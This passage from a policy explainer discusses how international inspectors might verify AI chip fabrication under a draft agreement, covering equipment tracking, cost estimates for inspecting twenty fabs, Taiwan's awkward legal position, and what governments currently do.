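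Wasil and colleagues point to the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme as a model for following equipment after a sale. Under the programme, the department checks some arms exports before it grants a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive.

The draft agreement would control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally trade AI chips with each other, but any transfer of the equipment would need the consent of every council member. This is because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a machine can produce chips for much longer. Without the consent rule, a country might join, buy a complete production line and then leave.

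These controls would miss a state that used older lithography machines, as SMIC does for its 7 nm chips. Far more of these older machines are in use, several companies make them, and owners sell them second-hand. Inspectors could probably register the ones in known advanced fabs, but would struggle to find every machine that had been resold.

### What would twenty sites cost?

The number of inspectors depends mostly on whether they visit or stay. The estimate below covers 20 sites and makes these assumptions:

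- At the Schedule 1 level, each site gets 8.2 inspector-days a year, as the OPCW's Schedule 1 facilities did on average in 2024. An inspector spends 100 days a year in the field.
- With continuous presence, one inspector is on duty at each site day and night, in three shifts. An inspector works 200 shifts a year.
- Each inspector-day costs €9,400, the OPCW's rough average, which includes office work and travel.

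| | Schedule 1 level | Continuous presence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days per site | 8.2 | 1,095 |
| Inspector-days for 20 sites | 164 | 21,900 |
| Field inspectors needed | 2 | 110 |
| Yearly cost | €1.5 million | €206 million |

The first figure is too low for a new agency. Two people could not form a Schedule 1 inspection team, and the agency would also need people to process declarations and train staff. An agency with 30 employees costing €200,000 each would need €6 million a year. Giving each site about 100 inspector-days, roughly what a large enrichment plant gets, would cost about €19 million.

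The second figure could be too high, because resident inspectors travel less, and 110 of them at €200,000 each would cost €22 million, excluding office staff. It could also be too low, because one person could not watch a site as large as TSMC's in Tainan. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping one person from each major bloc on site at all times. With two blocs, the cost would double to €412 million. If each site also needed €20 million of instruments that lasted five years, the total would be about €490 million.

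The INF Treaty's limit of 30 inspectors per site provides a rough check. At 20 sites, that would be 600 people, who would cost €120 million at €200,000 each, well within the range.

Even if inspections cost €490 million, or about $540 million, that would be less than 0.1% of the roughly $630 billion the world spent on chips in 2024. The draft agreement puts the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000, or just over $30,000 each. At $30,000 per chip, the 5.9 million AI chips that Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026 would bring in $177 billion, and the inspections would cost 0.3% of that.

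The sum is about three times what the IAEA spent on verification worldwide from its regular budget in 2024. Under the draft agreement, the members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, would pay it.

Lost production could easily cost more than the inspectors. On the same assumptions, Nvidia's sales come to about $485 million a day, so stopping production of these chips for just over one day a year would cost as much as the whole inspection system at its most expensive. A fab that runs around the clock has little spare capacity to make up the lost output. Mistakes would be expensive too. A pod holds 25 wafers, each with room for 60 dies. At a 72% yield, that is enough working dies for 540 two-die chips, which would sell for about $16 million at $30,000 each.

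Baker estimated in 2023 that interruptions from inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about 0.006% of the world's economic output, compared with about 0.002% for IAEA inspections. But the estimate assumes inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting it, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. That risk is a strong reason to prefer instruments and gate checks over frequent visits to the production line. For the same reason, an inspectorate should test its methods at a working fab before governments commit to them.

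### Taiwan's position

At least 14 of the 24 publicly named chip sites are in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW does not inspect its chemical plants. The convention also largely bans its parties from trading Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, which restricts Taiwanese companies even though Taiwan has no way to join.

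Taiwan's government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing the following year. Although the IAEA then also recognised Beijing, it continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Its documents call the island "Taiwan, China". The draft AI agreement describes Taiwan as outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but notes that Taiwan has repeatedly said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The draft proposes a similar arrangement for chips, in which Taiwan would accept the rules and admit inspectors without becoming a party.

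The nuclear arrangement worked partly because the United States had much influence over Taiwan. Taiwan worked secretly towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and American pressure ended the programme in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected. The United States also has influence over TSMC, which depends on American customers and equipment.

China's role would be harder to settle. It would sit on the council that governs the agreement, whose members could carry out their own checks as well as rely on the shared inspectorate. Taiwan would have good reason to fear that Chinese inspectors at TSMC would steal the company's methods or study the plants as military targets. China would object to any text that treated Taiwan as a state. Both sides might accept inspectors from neutral countries working under a separate agreement like the nuclear one.

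Taiwan would also need an explicit exception from the trade rules. The draft agreement would normally block sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to anyone outside a member state. Applied literally, that would cut off TSMC's plants in Taiwan from new equipment, even if they accepted all inspections.

### What governments do now

No government is publicly known to have offered international inspectors access to a chip fab. Existing AI laws mostly concern model developers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train. A US order from October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari points out that all three rely on developers' own figures for the computing power they use, with no independent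 technical check.

Export controls affect chip plants by letting the United States and its allies refuse sales, but they don't include a right to inspect the plants. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a policy paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, describes newer American proposals, the MATCH Act and a framework called Pax Silica, as moves towards lasting coalitions of allies on chips and AI infrastructure. The paper predicts that these coalitions will depend increasingly on technical proof that partners are following the rules.

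A coalition of allies could test inspections at one of its own fabs before any treaty with China existed. Baker argues for starting with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's non-proliferation checks covered only research reactors at first, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A trial among allies could show whether inspectors can work in a clean room without ruining wafers and whether the die accounts balance, but not whether TSMC would admit Chinese inspectors or SMIC would admit American ones.
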